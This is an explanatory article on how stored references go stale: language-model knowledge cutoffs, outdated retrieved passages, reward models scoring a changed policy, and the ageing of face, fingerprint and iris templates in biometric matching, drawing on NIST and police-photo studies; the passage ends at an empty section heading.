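# How stored references, world knowledge and reward signals go out of date in deployed AI

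## What it means for a stored reference to go out of date

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems judge the present against stored references, which are records of the past such as photographs, documents, facts learned in training and preferences that somebody stated. A reference goes out of date, or becomes stale, when it no longer matches what it represents.

An automatic border gate that compares a traveller's face with a ten-year-old passport photo may turn away the passport's rightful holder. The photo was a good likeness when the traveller applied, but the face has aged. Similarly, a language model asked about the prime minister may name someone who has since left office. That answer was correct when people wrote the texts from which the model learned. The same problem can arise when a company improves its chatbot with a reward model, a second model that scores the chatbot's responses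 by how much people would like them. The reward model learned from comparisons that people made last year between responses from last year's chatbot. Today's chatbot writes differently, and the scores may no longer match people's judgments.

A stored reference goes out of date when something changes between the time someone records it and the time a system uses it. The change may be in a person's face, the holder of an office, or the responses that need a score.

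### How references enter a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Developers pretrain it on a very large collection of writing. The network assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the training program adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the actual next piece more likely. The parameters come to store facts as a by-product, because a network that correctly continues "The capital of Germany is" must hold the answer in some form. The network learns dates less systematically. Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) point out in *MuLan*, a benchmark of changeable and unchangeable facts, that developers shuffle the training texts. One sentence may place the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon at Paris Saint-Germain and another at Juventus, and the network can process them in either order.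 After training, the parameters stay the same until the developers train the network again.

Retrieval adds a second store of references outside the network. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents or the web for passages that match the user's question and gives them to the model, which uses them to write an answer. This lets a model use facts newer than its training data, but the passages can also be out of date. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) objects that retrieval, in its usual form, has no representation of time. The search typically ranks passages by their similarity to the question, and an old version of a fact resembles the question about as closely as the new one. Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, gives the example of the cyclist Peter Sagan, who rode for Bora-Hansgrohe and later for TotalEnergies. If a user asks which team he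 rides for now, a sentence about either team matches the question. In a test on 468 facts that had changed, similarity search put an outdated version first for 53% of the questions.

A reward model holds references of another kind, namely human judgements. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) outlines the standard procedure. Raters see a prompt with two responses, A and B, and choose the one they prefer. The reward model, usually a small addition to a pretrained language model, gives each response a score r. The Bradley-Terry formula turns two scores into the probability that a rater prefers A:

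P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives A about 73%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. The developers then use the reward model to train the chatbot, which in this setting is called the "policy", meaning a rule for producing responses. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the policy towards responses that score well. The policy therefore changes while the reward model is judging it.

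### Age, staleness and validity intervals

The age of a reference is the time between when it was recorded and when it is used. Age depends only on time, but staleness depends on what has happened in the world. A fifty-year-old record of someone's place of birth can still be correct, while a record of a share price can be stale within a second.

Engineers who study sensors and networks have precisely separated the age of stored information from its accuracy. *The Age of Incorrect Information* (Maatouk, Kriouile and colleagues, 2019) considers a monitor that receives occasional reports about a distant machine. The usual measure, the time since the last report, keeps growing even if the machine's state has not changed and the monitor's information is still correct. A plain error count treats every moment of error the same, however long the error has lasted, although a machine that has overheated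 for an hour is in more danger than one that has overheated for a minute. The paper's measure is zero while the stored information is right and grows with time once it becomes wrong.

Some authors use "age" to mean the time since a record went out of date, rather than the time since it was made. Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, set the age of a copied web page to zero for as long as the copy matches the original. Suppose a clerk records an office-holder in January 2024, the office changes hands in July 2025, and a system uses the record in December 2025. The record was made 23 months ago but has been out of date for five months, which is its age in Cho and Garcia-Molina's sense.

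*The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) treats a fact as a function of time that is constant over successive intervals. The fact "head coach of Paris Saint-Germain" has a list of holders h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, each with a start and an end date. If v(t) is the correct answer at time t, then v(t) = hᵢ whenever tᵢ(start) ≤ t < tᵢ(end), and each of these periods is called a validity interval. A reference recorded at time s and used at time t has age t − s, and it is stale if v(s) ≠ v(t). For a language model, s is the date its training data end.

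Wikidata, a public database of structured facts, attaches start and end times to many of its entries, and researchers use these times as validity intervals. *AKEW* (2024), a benchmark for editing the facts in language models, finds updates by comparing an entry's current value with its value just before a chosen date. One of its examples is a change of British prime minister.

With a full list of holders, one can also sort wrong answers by their origin. Elbadry and colleagues asked an older model, Llama 2, who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026. It named Thomas Tuchel, a past coach, when the right answer was Luis Enrique. They call this stale recall, meaning a wrong answer that was right when the training data were written. For the Croatian club NK Lokomotiva, the same model gave a name that is not on the list of coaches, which they call confabulation. Only stale recall is caused by ageing.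 A stored record with a clerical error is not stale either, because it was wrong from the start.

Under this definition, a stale record can become correct again without anyone editing it. If a politician loses office and later wins it back, v returns to its earlier value, which the record still holds.

### Sudden change, slow change and new inputs

A record of who holds an office becomes wrong on the day the office changes hands. A face changes gradually, so deciding when a stored photo is out of date requires a threshold. The photo is stale once the difference between the recorded face and the present one exceeds some amount c. Somebody has to choose c, and two operators with different tolerances will judge the same photo to be out of date at different times. Evaluators of biometric systems avoid having to set a single date by measuring error rates, such as the share of genuine travellers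 whom the gate wrongly rejects.

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) calls a change abrupt if it starts and ends at the same point, and incremental if one state evolves continuously, as a face does. It calls a change gradual only if an old and a new state exist side by side and the new one appears more and more often, as when a new spelling replaces an old one. This differs from everyday usage, in which a face changes gradually.

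Some things change both gradually and suddenly. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) simulates people whose values adapt to a social environment that drifts in small random steps and occasionally jumps. Each person has an AI assistant that estimates their values and, at every step, moves the estimate part of the way towards their current values. Such an estimate has no single recording date, but it can still be stale. If a person's values drift steadily in one direction and the assistant closes a tenth of the gap at each step, algebra shows that the estimate's lag settles at ten steps' worth of change.

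The reward model raises a different problem because the inputs it is applied to may change. Statisticians describe a prediction task by its inputs X and the correct outputs y. *Covariate shift* is a change in P(X), how often different inputs occur, while P(y|X), the probability of each output for a given input, stays the same. *Concept drift*, in the narrow sense, is a change in P(y|X) itself. *CaDrift* (2026) illustrates covariate shift with car recognition, where the weather changes the camera's images but not what counts as a car.

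Authors do not agree on the terms. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a survey, applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution of X and y, including covariate shift. Others call a change in P(X) "virtual" drift and a change in P(y|X) "real" drift. "Distributional shift" is the least consistently used term. *CaDrift* uses it for a change in P(y|X), whereas *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) uses it for a change in P(X), in which a reward model trained on one policy's responses must score those of a very different policy.

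In the narrow sense of the terms, the former prime minister is a case of concept drift, because the question is the same but the correct answer has changed. A reward model used to score a new policy is a case of covariate shift. The raters might still make every choice recorded in its training data, but its scores can be wrong because a model fitted to a finite set of examples is reliable only near those examples. For this reason, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) advises developers to collect comparisons on responses from closely related models. This shift depends little on calendar time, since a policy can move far from its starting point within a single training run, while a reward model for a policy that nobody retrains may score much the same responses for years. If the raters' tastes also change, the reward model is subject to concept drift as well.

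An ageing face involves both kinds of change. Suppose the input is the measured difference between the live image and the stored photo, and the output is whether they show the same person. As the years pass, genuine travellers look less like their photos, so the inputs shift. The relation between input and output also shifts, because a given large difference is weaker evidence of an impostor than it was in the first year.

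An operator can detect covariate shift from the inputs alone, for instance by observing that responses have grown longer. Detecting a change in P(y|X) typically takes labelled data, meaning new examples with known correct answers, according to *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*. For example, an operator can't tell from the question "Who is the prime minister?" that an election has changed the answer.

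### The constant-rate model

How much of a store of references is stale after a given time? The simplest model assumes that every item changes at random moments, independently of the others, at the same average rate λ (lambda). In any short period of length d, a share λd of the items that are still valid changes. The valid share therefore shrinks in proportion to its own size, and at age a it equals

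exp(−λa)

If items change at random at a constant average rate λ, the share that is stale at age a is 1 − exp(−λa), and half are stale after the half-life, ln 2/λ. Cho and Garcia-Molina used this model for copies of web pages, and report that it fit the changes in real pages well in data from 270 web sites over more than four months.

In a hypothetical case where λ is 0.2 a year, an item changes once in five years on average. After 18 months, λa is 0.3 and exp(−0.3) is about 0.74, so about 26% of the items are stale. The figure is lower than 30% because some items change more than once, and only the first change makes an item stale. The half-life is 0.693/0.2, or about 3.5 years. The formula treats every change as permanent, so it overstates staleness when old values can return.

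A larger fault is the assumption that every item changes at the same rate. Suppose 80% of the items never change and the other 20% change once a year on average. The average rate is again 0.2 a year, but the share of stale items is very different from what it would be if every item changed at that rate.

| Age | Stale, if all items change at 0.2 a year | Stale, in the mixed store | Stale, among the changeable items only |
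|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 26% | 16% | 78% |
| 5 years | 63% | 20% | 99% |
| 10 years | 86% | 20% | over 99% |

The single rate overstates how quickly the store as a whole goes out of date and greatly understates how quickly the items that change do. A system that relied on it would treat thousands of correct facts as unreliable and most of the outdated ones as reliable.

Real knowledge is a mix of facts that change and facts that don't. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sorted 100 randomly chosen entities, such as people, places and chemical compounds, by how likely knowledge about them was to change. It judged that this knowledge would never change for 46% of them, was unlikely to change for 29%, and was likely to change for 25%. These are forecasts about a small sample, but they agree with what medical records suggest. In *Not All Memories Age the Same*, Karhade (2026) contrasts a patient's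 genetic mutation, which a laboratory identifies once and which remains true for life, with a blood-pressure reading that may be stale the next day. He tested the effect of ignoring this difference, using 200 queries on an artificial database. A search that marked down all facts by age at the same rate scored 0.015 on a ranking measure that runs from 0 to 1, while a search that ignored age scored 0.274. Using separate rates for different kinds of fact, settings and subjects raised the score to 0.260, still slightly below that of the search that ignored age.

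Karhade also fitted a more flexible curve, in which the valid share is exp(−(a/τ)^κ). Here τ (tau) sets the time scale and κ (kappa) the shape. The curve is the constant-rate model when κ = 1, and when κ is below 1, an item becomes less likely to change the longer it has lasted. In facts from 107 Wikipedia articles, κ was below 1 for every group that showed changes. A mixture of items with different constant rates produces the same pattern, so this result doesn't show that individual facts become more stable with age. In the mixed store above, most of the changeable items have dropped out of the valid set after 18 months, and the average rate among the remaining items has fallen from 0.2 to about 0.05 a year, although no single item has become more stable.

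The measured rate of change also depends on what counts as a change. Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, fitted a separate half-life to the web pages behind each of several classes of question. Pages for fast-moving topics, such as live scores and prices, had a half-life of three hours. Pages for "timeless" questions, about history and definitions, had a half-life of 22 days. The facts themselves cannot change that fast, but the fit counted any alteration to a page's main text. A small language model judged 396 of the altered cases and classed only 34.3% of the alterations as affecting the correctness of the answer. Counting edits therefore exaggerates how fast facts change, and it also misses facts that change while the page stays the same.

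## How faces and fingerprints drift away from their enrolled templates

An automatic border gate compares two templates, which are lists of numbers that describe a face. Software finds and aligns the face in the stored passport photo, and a neural network turns it into the first template. A camera at the gate then takes a new photo of the traveller, and the same network makes the second template from that. A comparison program measures how alike the two templates are and returns a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold set by the operator, the gate opens. Fingerprint systems work in much the same way, although their templates usually record the places where ridges end or split.

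### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face-recognition algorithms that developers submit. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains that a similarity score is not the probability that two photos show the same person. One developer's scores may run from 0 to 1 and another's from 300 to 10,000. A threshold that suits one version of an algorithm may not suit the next.

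A threshold produces two error rates. Testers measure the false non-match rate (FNMR) as the share of same-person photo pairs that score below the threshold. In these cases, the gate would wrongly turn the traveller away. Testers measure the false match rate (FMR) as the share of pairs showing two different people of similar age, sex and ethnicity that score at or above the threshold. A higher threshold lets in fewer impostors but turns away more rightful holders. Operators usually decide how many false matches they can tolerate, set the threshold accordingly, and accept the resulting FNMR.

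Face recognition systems usually can't adjust the match threshold for each person, so a traveller with a nine-year-old photo must reach the same score as one whose photo is a month old.

*Face Recognition Performance Under Aging* (Deb, Best-Rowden and Jain, 2017) gives examples from police files. A commercial algorithm compared photos of one person at 19 and at 25 and returned a score of 0.41. The threshold was 0.42 for a false match rate of 0.1% and 0.49 for a rate of 0.01%, so the algorithm would have rejected this person at either setting. Another person, photographed at 30 and at 35, scored 0.39.

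Ageing lowers the similarity scores of same-person pairs but has much less effect on pairs of different people, whose scores are already low, because it doesn't tend to make one person's face more like another's passport photo. At a fixed threshold, the false non-match rate therefore rises as the reference gets older, while the false match rate stays about the same. This is better for security than a rising false match rate, since the system inconveniences more rightful holders but doesn't admit more impostors.

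### The permanence ratio

Harvey, Campbell and Adler, in *Characterization of biometric template aging in a multi-year, multi-vendor longitudinal fingerprint matching*, express the loss as a ratio, which they call biometric permanence:

permanence after time t = (1 − FNMR after time t) / (1 − FNMR at the start)

Permanence is the share of genuine comparisons that the system still accepts, divided by the share it accepted at the start. Both shares must be measured at the same false match rate. A template that never aged would have a permanence of 1. If the false non-match rate rises from 0.5% to 2%, permanence is 0.98/0.995, or about 0.985.

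That figure looks close to perfect, but the system now rejects four times as many rightful holders as before. A rise in FNMR from 10% to 11.4% gives nearly the same permanence, though rejections grow by only about a seventh. Permanence is useful for comparing devices that start from different error rates, but an operator who has to staff a desk for rejected travellers needs the FNMR itself.

Here, Harvey and colleagues drop the assumption, made in their earlier paper, that the false match rate (FMR) stays constant at a fixed threshold. If scores from comparing different people also drift, the researchers move the threshold by the same amount to keep the FMR constant, then count the genuine comparisons that still pass.

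### What police photos show about adult faces

Measuring ageing requires many photos of the same people over many years, and public collections are too small for this. Deb and colleagues mention one with 82 people, and another in which only 317 people have at least five photos spread over at least five years. Police forces have far more of these photos because they photograph repeat offenders at each arrest. Their study used 147,784 photos of 18,007 people from the sheriff's office of Pinellas County, Florida, taken between 1994 and 2010. It also used 82,450 photos of 9,572 people from the Michigan State Police, taken between 2002 and 2015. Everyone in the data was an adult whose photos covered at least five years.

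The researchers compared each person's later photos with their first, which served as the reference. They set the thresholds using billions of comparisons between different people. They tested two commercial algorithms, or matchers, COTS-A and COTS-B (for "commercial off the shelf"). They ran COTS-B only on the Michigan photos because its developer had trained it on the Pinellas ones.

With the COTS-A matcher, same-person scores on the Pinellas photos fell by 0.143 standard deviations a year, measured against the spread of all same-person scores. At that rate, the average person's score fell by one standard deviation in about seven years. On the Michigan photos, the same drop took 9.3 years with COTS-A and 9.7 years with COTS-B.

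The study also estimates how long a photo remains usable, defined as the time until fewer than 99% of people have trend lines above the threshold for a false match rate of 0.01%. For COTS-A on the Pinellas photos, that time was 10.5 years. The researchers report a significant loss of accuracy after 8.5 years, the lower of the two limits in the study's summary. Many countries issue passports for ten years, so these limits fall close to the end of a passport's life, though police and passport photos differ in quality. The limits are based on each person's trend line, and single scores scatter around that line, so some comparisons fail well before the line reaches the threshold.

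Best-Rowden and Jain had earlier run the same analysis on the Pinellas photos with an older version of COTS-A and found a limit of 6.5 years. On a second police file, with another matcher, they found a limit of 5.5 years. When they relaxed the FMR to 0.1%, which lowers the threshold, the limits rose to 8.5 and 8.0 years.

### Why a better matcher makes the same photos last longer

The limit for the same Pinellas photos rose from 6.5 years with the older version of COTS-A to 10.5 years with the newer one, even though the newer version's scores fell slightly faster as faces aged. They fell by 0.143 standard deviations a year, against 0.136 for the older version, which Deb and colleagues take as a hint that the older version was slightly more robust to ageing.

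The newer version was better at telling people apart. Its same-person scores started further above the threshold, so they could fall for longer before reaching it. Deb and colleagues' estimates imply that the threshold was roughly 1.8 standard deviations below the average same-person score for the older version and roughly 2.8 below it for the newer one.

To see how much this margin matters, suppose same-person scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve whose average falls by 0.14 standard deviations a year while its spread stays the same. One matcher's threshold is three standard deviations below the average score at enrolment, and another's is four below.

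| Years since enrolment | FNMR, threshold 3 below | FNMR, threshold 4 below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 1.1% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| 15 | 18% | 2.9% |

Both matchers lose the same amount of similarity each year, but after ten years the one with a permanence of about 0.946 rejects about twelve times as many people as the one with a permanence of about 0.995. Errors also accelerate even though scores fall at a constant rate, because more scores drop below the threshold each year than the year before. A short test can therefore make a matcher look almost immune to ageing when its scores are falling at the usual rate.

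No single error rate describes how fast faces age. An error rate measured over ten years depends on the face, the matcher and the threshold, so it goes out of date when the operator installs a new matcher.

### People age at different rates

Police files would give misleading results in the simplest kind of ageing study, which sorts comparisons by the time between the photos and averages the scores in each group. One person may have 60 photos and another five, and the dates differ for everyone. The 12-year and two-year comparisons therefore don't come from the same group of people, and a difference between their averages may reflect who is in each group. Fitting a single line to all the scores is also flawed, because it treats 59 comparisons with the same first photo as independent evidence. If that photo was poor, all 59 scores will be low.

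Deb and colleagues used a mixed-effects model, which gives every person a line of their own and at the same time estimates how the lines vary across the population. For person i, the score after time t is

score = (γ₀ + b₀ᵢ) + (γ₁ + b₁ᵢ) × t + ε

Here γ₀ (gamma) is the average starting score and γ₁ is the average change per year. The terms b₀ᵢ and b₁ᵢ are person i's departures from those averages, and ε (epsilon) is the scatter of single scores around that person's line. A few photos give little information about a person's slope, so the model pulls their estimate towards the average.

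In the Pinellas photos, the slopes have an estimated variance of 0.0036, or a standard deviation of 0.06 a year around the average loss of 0.143. If the slopes follow a normal curve, 95% of people's scores fall by between about 0.03 and 0.26 standard deviations a year. Someone at the fast end loses as much in four years as someone at the slow end loses in about forty. The Michigan estimates vary even more, and taken literally they imply that about one person in nine has scores that stay level or rise over time. Because faces don't grow younger, a straight line and a normal curve probably describe some of these people badly. The researchers found that the scatter around the lines was not normal, so they redrew the sample of people 1,000 times and refitted the model to each new sample.

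Match scores fall at different rates for different people, which affects who gets rejected. If a score is low because of bad lighting or an odd expression, the traveller can try again and will probably pass. Someone whose trend line has fallen below the threshold will fail on most attempts. At any given age of photo, ageing therefore repeatedly causes the same people to be rejected, which an average false non-match rate (FNMR) doesn't show.

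The same model can separate ageing from poor photography. When Deb and colleagues added a measure of photo quality, the estimated yearly loss shrank only from 0.143 to 0.140 on the Pinellas photos, and by about an eighth for the two matchers on the Michigan photos. Most of the decline therefore remains after allowing for quality, at least as far as their measure captures it.

### Fingerprints

Fingerprint match scores can fall over time without causing errors. Deb and colleagues report that Yoon and Jain followed the prints of 15,597 people for up to 12 years. Scores between prints from the same person declined, but accuracy remained stable at false match rates between 0.01% and 0.00001%. The scores had started far enough above the match threshold that they rarely fell to it.

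Harvey and colleagues ran a smaller study under more controlled conditions. They collected prints from about 200 participants in each of four years (2006, 2008, 2012 and 2013), with two visits about two weeks apart each year. More than 70 people took part in all four years. At each visit, participants enrolled their fingers and then presented them again on a range of commercial scanners, in an order shuffled by software.

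Controlled conditions still vary from year to year. Dry air changes how a finger prints, staff get better at guiding people, and scanner glass gets scratched. Harvey and colleagues use the term "visit bias" for the effect of such factors on a whole visit. In a study of small changes, this bias can hide ageing or be mistaken for it.

They get round this problem by comparing prints both forwards and backwards in time. Everyone enrolled and presented a finger at every visit, so they can match a 2013 print against a 2006 template and a 2006 print against a 2013 template. They add these two scores, subtract the two scores from same-visit comparisons, and halve the result.

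Suppose a finger's true score is 100 on the day of enrolment and 95 after seven years. Suppose also that conditions in 2013 were better, which adds 3 points to any score that uses a 2013 template and 2 points to any score that uses a 2013 print. The four measured scores are then:

- 2006 template, 2013 print: 95 + 2 = 97
- 2013 template, 2006 print: 95 + 3 = 98
- 2006 template, 2006 print: 100
- 2013 template, 2013 print: 100 + 3 + 2 = 105

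A researcher who compared only the first and third scores would conclude that the finger had lost 3 points. The combined formula gives (97 + 98 − 100 − 105)/2 = −5, which is the true change. Each bias is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. The method assumes that biases add to the score and that a template's bias doesn't depend on which print it is compared with.

After correction, permanence over seven years ranged from 92.4% to 100% across the ten scanners for which the study gives results, and only two reached 100%. At 92.4%, about 76 of every 1,000 genuine comparisons that passed at first would fail seven years later. All ten scanners read fingers from the same group of participants over the same years, so most of the difference between them must come from the scanners and their matching software.

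The two scanners at 100% had completely separated same-person and different-person scores from the start, and the two groups still didn't overlap after seven years. The fingers may still have aged, because the FNMR rises only when genuine scores cross the threshold, and none were near it. Harvey and colleagues note that a larger study would have been more likely to detect ageing on those devices. Researchers have disagreed over the same problem with irises, where distances between templates can grow without a measurable rise in rejections.

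### Children and teenagers

Most of what is known about ageing adult faces doesn't carry over to children. *NIST Symposium*, a set of slides by Grother, Ngan and Watson on NIST's tests, shows that face recognition often fails across the ten years between the ages of about 12 and 22, but rarely across the ten years between 22 and 32. A photo's age is therefore a poor guide to how stale it is unless one also knows how old the person was when it was taken.

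A young face is harder to recognise for two reasons, which most tests don't separate. It changes quickly, so a reference soon goes out of date, and it may also be less distinctive to a matcher on the day of enrolment. In Grother (2014), a NIST presentation on visa photos, miss rates ranged from about 2% to 80% across age groups from babies to people over 55, and the algorithms recognised children less reliably than adults. The babies' photos were on average 1.6 years apart, which is long enough for an infant's face to change a great deal, so the miss rates alone can't show how much of the difficulty was there at enrolment. To find out, researchers have to photograph the same children repeatedly and compare each new photo with the first, as Deb and colleagues did with adults, and also measure how well the matcher performs on two photos from the same day.

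False matches are also more common among children, whereas ageing in adults barely affects the false match rate. Apple warns that a stranger is more likely to be able to unlock a phone with Face ID if its owner is under 13, because a child's facial features may not have fully developed. A new photo doesn't solve this, because young faces resemble one another. If an operator lowers the match threshold so that fewer children are rejected when compared with their own old photos, more children will match someone else's.

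### Searches after ten years or more

A border gate compares a traveller with one reference. Police and immigration services often search a whole database for a face, which is harder because any stranger in the database might score too high. NIST defines the false negative identification rate, or miss rate, as the share of searches that fail to return the right person with a score at or above the threshold.

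In a set of slides, Grother and colleagues report a test in which an algorithm searched for border-crossing photos in a database of 1.6 million people. NIST balanced the 3.8 million searches by sex, age group and years between the photos. An algorithm that Clearview AI delivered in February 2024 had miss rates after ten years of 15.5% for females and 22.3% for males, almost certainly among people enrolled as teenagers. This age group is inferred from the same slide, which describes ten years as a long time for a teenager and notes that men are easier to recognise than women except in the teens. The higher miss rate for males fits that exception. Accuracy was best for people between 30 and 60.

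Two other findings from these tests fit the pattern in the police photos. Apart from higher rates among teenagers, a Panasonic algorithm's miss rate rose only slowly as the gap grew from 10 to 15 years. Some algorithms also did much better than others on the same searches, as we would expect if the margin above the threshold matters as much as the ageing of the face.

That margin has grown. According to Grother and colleagues, algorithms from one American developer, Rank One Computing, had an FNMR of 28% in 2017 and less than 0.2% in 2023, at an FMR of one in a million. These are overall rates rather than rates for old photos. Still, an operator who kept the 2017 algorithm would wrongly reject far more people for reasons unrelated to ageing than a current algorithm does for all reasons combined.

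### Where face recognition stands in 2026

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) attributed most of the remaining face recognition errors to long-term ageing, facial injury and poor images. Errors have become much rarer since then, but ageing is still among the causes. Patrick Grother, who presents NIST's results, lists four sources of remaining error in *Face Recognition* (2026): very poor images, long-term ageing, children and injury.

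Grother illustrates the progress in face recognition with two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. For each algorithm, he gives the similarity score and the share of different-person pairs that would score at least as high. That share was 0.48 for one algorithm from 2014, so it scored the two photos about as it might score photos of two strangers. Another from the same year did better, at 0.002, but still failed to match them. Two algorithms from 2024 and 2025 matched them strongly, with shares below one in two million. This is only one pair, and Lennon's appearance changed in more ways than age, so the example shows that recent algorithms tolerate changes in appearance generally, rather than ageing specifically.

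In a second demonstration, Grother added his own 2004 portrait to a database of 12 million other people. Searches with a photo taken 17 years later returned the portrait in first place with a high score. One adult's result is weak evidence about the population, because some people age several times faster than others. Grother writes that a face search will succeed if the algorithm is recent and among the best, the person is in the database, the images are good and unmanipulated, and the stored photo is "not more than X years old". He doesn't give a value for X, and no single value would suit both a 12-year-old and a 40-year-old, or two algorithms with different margins.

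NIST has been extending its face tests to longer gaps between photos. A separate ageing test in NIST (2021) searched 3 million people using police photos taken up to 18 years after each person's first. In November 2024, Biometric Update's *Iris biometric verification, palm prints tests and cheat sheets coming from NIST* reported plans to lengthen the gaps in NIST's face tests from 10 and 12 years to 20. In March 2026, the one-to-one tests still included a category for police photos taken at least 12 years apart, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

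Grother advises operators to update their algorithms regularly. Each developer uses its own template format, and a new algorithm generally can't read old templates, so the operator must make new ones from the stored photos. An operator who kept only the templates would have to photograph everyone again. The new templates still represent people as they looked when photographed, so a template made this year from a 2004 portrait is a 22-year-old reference.

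## Whether irises age, and why two research groups disagreed

For years, engineers assumed that an iris, unlike a face, needs to be enrolled only once in a lifetime. John Daugman, who devised a widely used recognition algorithm, wrote in a 1994 patent that iris texture was "essentially immutable over a person's life". Kevin Bowyer, whose group later challenged this assumption, says in the University of Notre Dame's *New Notre Dame research raises questions about iris recognition systems* that nobody looked for ageing because everyone believed there was none.

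An iris camera photographs the coloured ring around the pupil in infrared light. Software finds the ring's inner and outer edges, unrolls it into a strip of standard size, and turns the texture into a string of bits. To compare two irises, the software calculates the share of bits that differ, called the Hamming distance. Identical strings have a distance of 0, and irises of different people usually differ by a little under 0.5. A low distance means a good match, the reverse of the similarity scores used for faces. The system rejects anyone whose distance is above a set threshold.

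### The Notre Dame studies

Baker, Bowyer and colleagues (2011), in *Empirical Evidence for Increased False Reject Rate with Time Lapse*, used 6,797 images they had taken of 46 irises from 23 people between 2004 and 2008, with one camera in one studio. They compared same-eye pairs taken at most 120 days apart with pairs taken at least 1,200 days apart. At a fixed threshold, the long-gap pairs produced about 50% more false rejections, although the increase ranged from about 40% to 150% across three algorithms. With each algorithm, the average match distance was larger for the long-gap pairs in at least 38 of the 46 irises.

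The group then looked for causes other than ageing. Nobody had started or stopped wearing contact lenses. A second, rarely used camera of the same model gave almost the same distances, which made a worn sensor unlikely. Changes in pupil size correlated only weakly with changes in distance, so the group ruled those out too. They left open the possibility that people present their eyes differently after a few years, and didn't conclude that the iris itself had changed.

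Fenker and Bowyer (2012), in *Analysis of Template Aging in Iris Biometrics*, used a newer set of images and reported that the FNMR rose by 153% over three years (95% confidence interval 85% to 307%). The starting rate matters as much as the increase. In *IREX VI* (2013), a NIST report on the dispute, Tabassi, Quinn and Chumakov give the two rates as 0.096 and 0.243 and read them as nearly 10% and nearly 25%. The figures were probably already percentages (0.096% and 0.243%), since Mehrotra, Vatsa and colleagues (2013), in *Does Iris Change Over Time?*, found rates of about 0.1% when they ran the same company's software on 2008–2010 images from Fenker and Bowyer's group. If so, the 153% increase rests on about five rejections in 5,244 short-gap comparisons and about 51 in 20,888 long-gap ones.

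Newspapers and magazines reported that ageing eyes would defeat iris scanners, and several government agencies asked NIST to resolve the contradiction.

### What NIST found in border records

Tabassi and colleagues analysed data from NEXUS, a Canadian programme in which registered travellers cross the border by looking into an iris camera. The border agency gave them 5.7 million Hamming distances from about 350,000 people, recorded up to nine years after enrolment, but no images. They used a mixed-effects model, which fits a separate line to each eye's distances, and added terms for pupil size. Deb and colleagues later used the same type of model for faces.

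Their best estimate comes from 7,876 eyes of travellers who had used the gates at least 40 times over at least four years. The average distance rose by 8 × 10⁻⁷ a day, or about 0.003 per decade. A single eye's distance ordinarily varies by about 0.04 between crossings, so at this rate the average person's enrolment would last a lifetime.

Some eyes changed much faster, by the equivalent of 0.07 or more in ten years, which the report attributes to disease, new contact lenses, eye surgery or noise in the data. To see how common this was, the researchers tested whether each eye's distances were higher in the second half of its record than in the first. About 1% of eyes showed a significant increase at the 1% level, which is roughly what chance alone would produce. Distances rose three to four times as fast among travellers who had enrolled on an older model of camera, though still by only about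 0.011 in ten years, and this difference remains unexplained.

### Pupil size as a rival explanation

A pupil widens and narrows with light, tiredness and drugs. A wide pupil squeezes the iris into a narrower ring, and unrolling the ring doesn't fully undo the distortion. The distance between two photos of the same eye is therefore larger when the pupil sizes differ, even if the photos were taken in quick succession. *Visible Iris Area as a Quality Metric for Reliable Iris Recognition* (2025) describes an experiment by Tomeo-Reyes and colleagues on 59 patients whose pupils had been dilated with medication. The false non-match rate (FNMR) was 32.76% at a false match rate of 0.02%.

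NIST measured the pupils in Notre Dame's 2008–2010 images. *Quantifying Biometric Permanence Using Operational Data* (Grother, Matey and colleagues, 2014) reports that average dilation, the pupil's radius divided by the iris's radius, was 0.436 in spring 2008, 0.467 in 2009 and 0.395 in 2010. Pupils shrink as people age, but over two years that would lower the figure by only about 0.004. Something else had changed in the studio, most likely the lighting.

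The pattern of errors also fits pupil size better than ageing. If irises aged steadily, a one-year gap would raise the error rate by the same amount whichever year it began in, and a two-year gap would raise it more. Tabassi and colleagues found that comparisons between images from 2008 and 2009 were nearly as good as comparisons within a single semester. Comparisons between 2009 and 2010, when pupils had shrunk most, failed about as often as those between 2008 and 2010.

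They then corrected each score for pupil size:

corrected distance = measured distance − βᵢ × difference in dilation

Here βᵢ (beta) describes how strongly eye i's distances depend on dilation, and the researchers estimated it separately for each eye. The formula doesn't include the time between photos. After the correction, most of the increase over time disappeared with the eight algorithms they tested. This is good evidence that pupil size mattered, but it probably overstates how much, because dilation and date changed together in these images. If there was any genuine ageing, an estimate of βᵢ that ignores date will absorb some of it. NIST also had no access to the 2011 images behind the 153% figure, and reanalysed only the 2008–2010 set, for which Fenker and Bowyer had reported a rise of 82%.

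Mehrotra and colleagues, who belonged to neither group, reproduced the rise in rejections and examined the rejected images. All 17 false rejections between 2008 and 2009 involved one blurred photo, which also failed against other photos from 2009. In the 2004–2008 images, rejections rose from 815 to 1,280 between two groups of about 130,000 comparisons each. The researchers attributed these mainly to blur, eyelids covering the iris, and differences in pupil size. They argue that ageing can't be the cause, because other photos of the same eye from the same session matched. That conclusion is too strong, because a small permanent change would move all of an eye's distances towards the threshold, and only those already close to it would cross.

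### Two definitions of ageing

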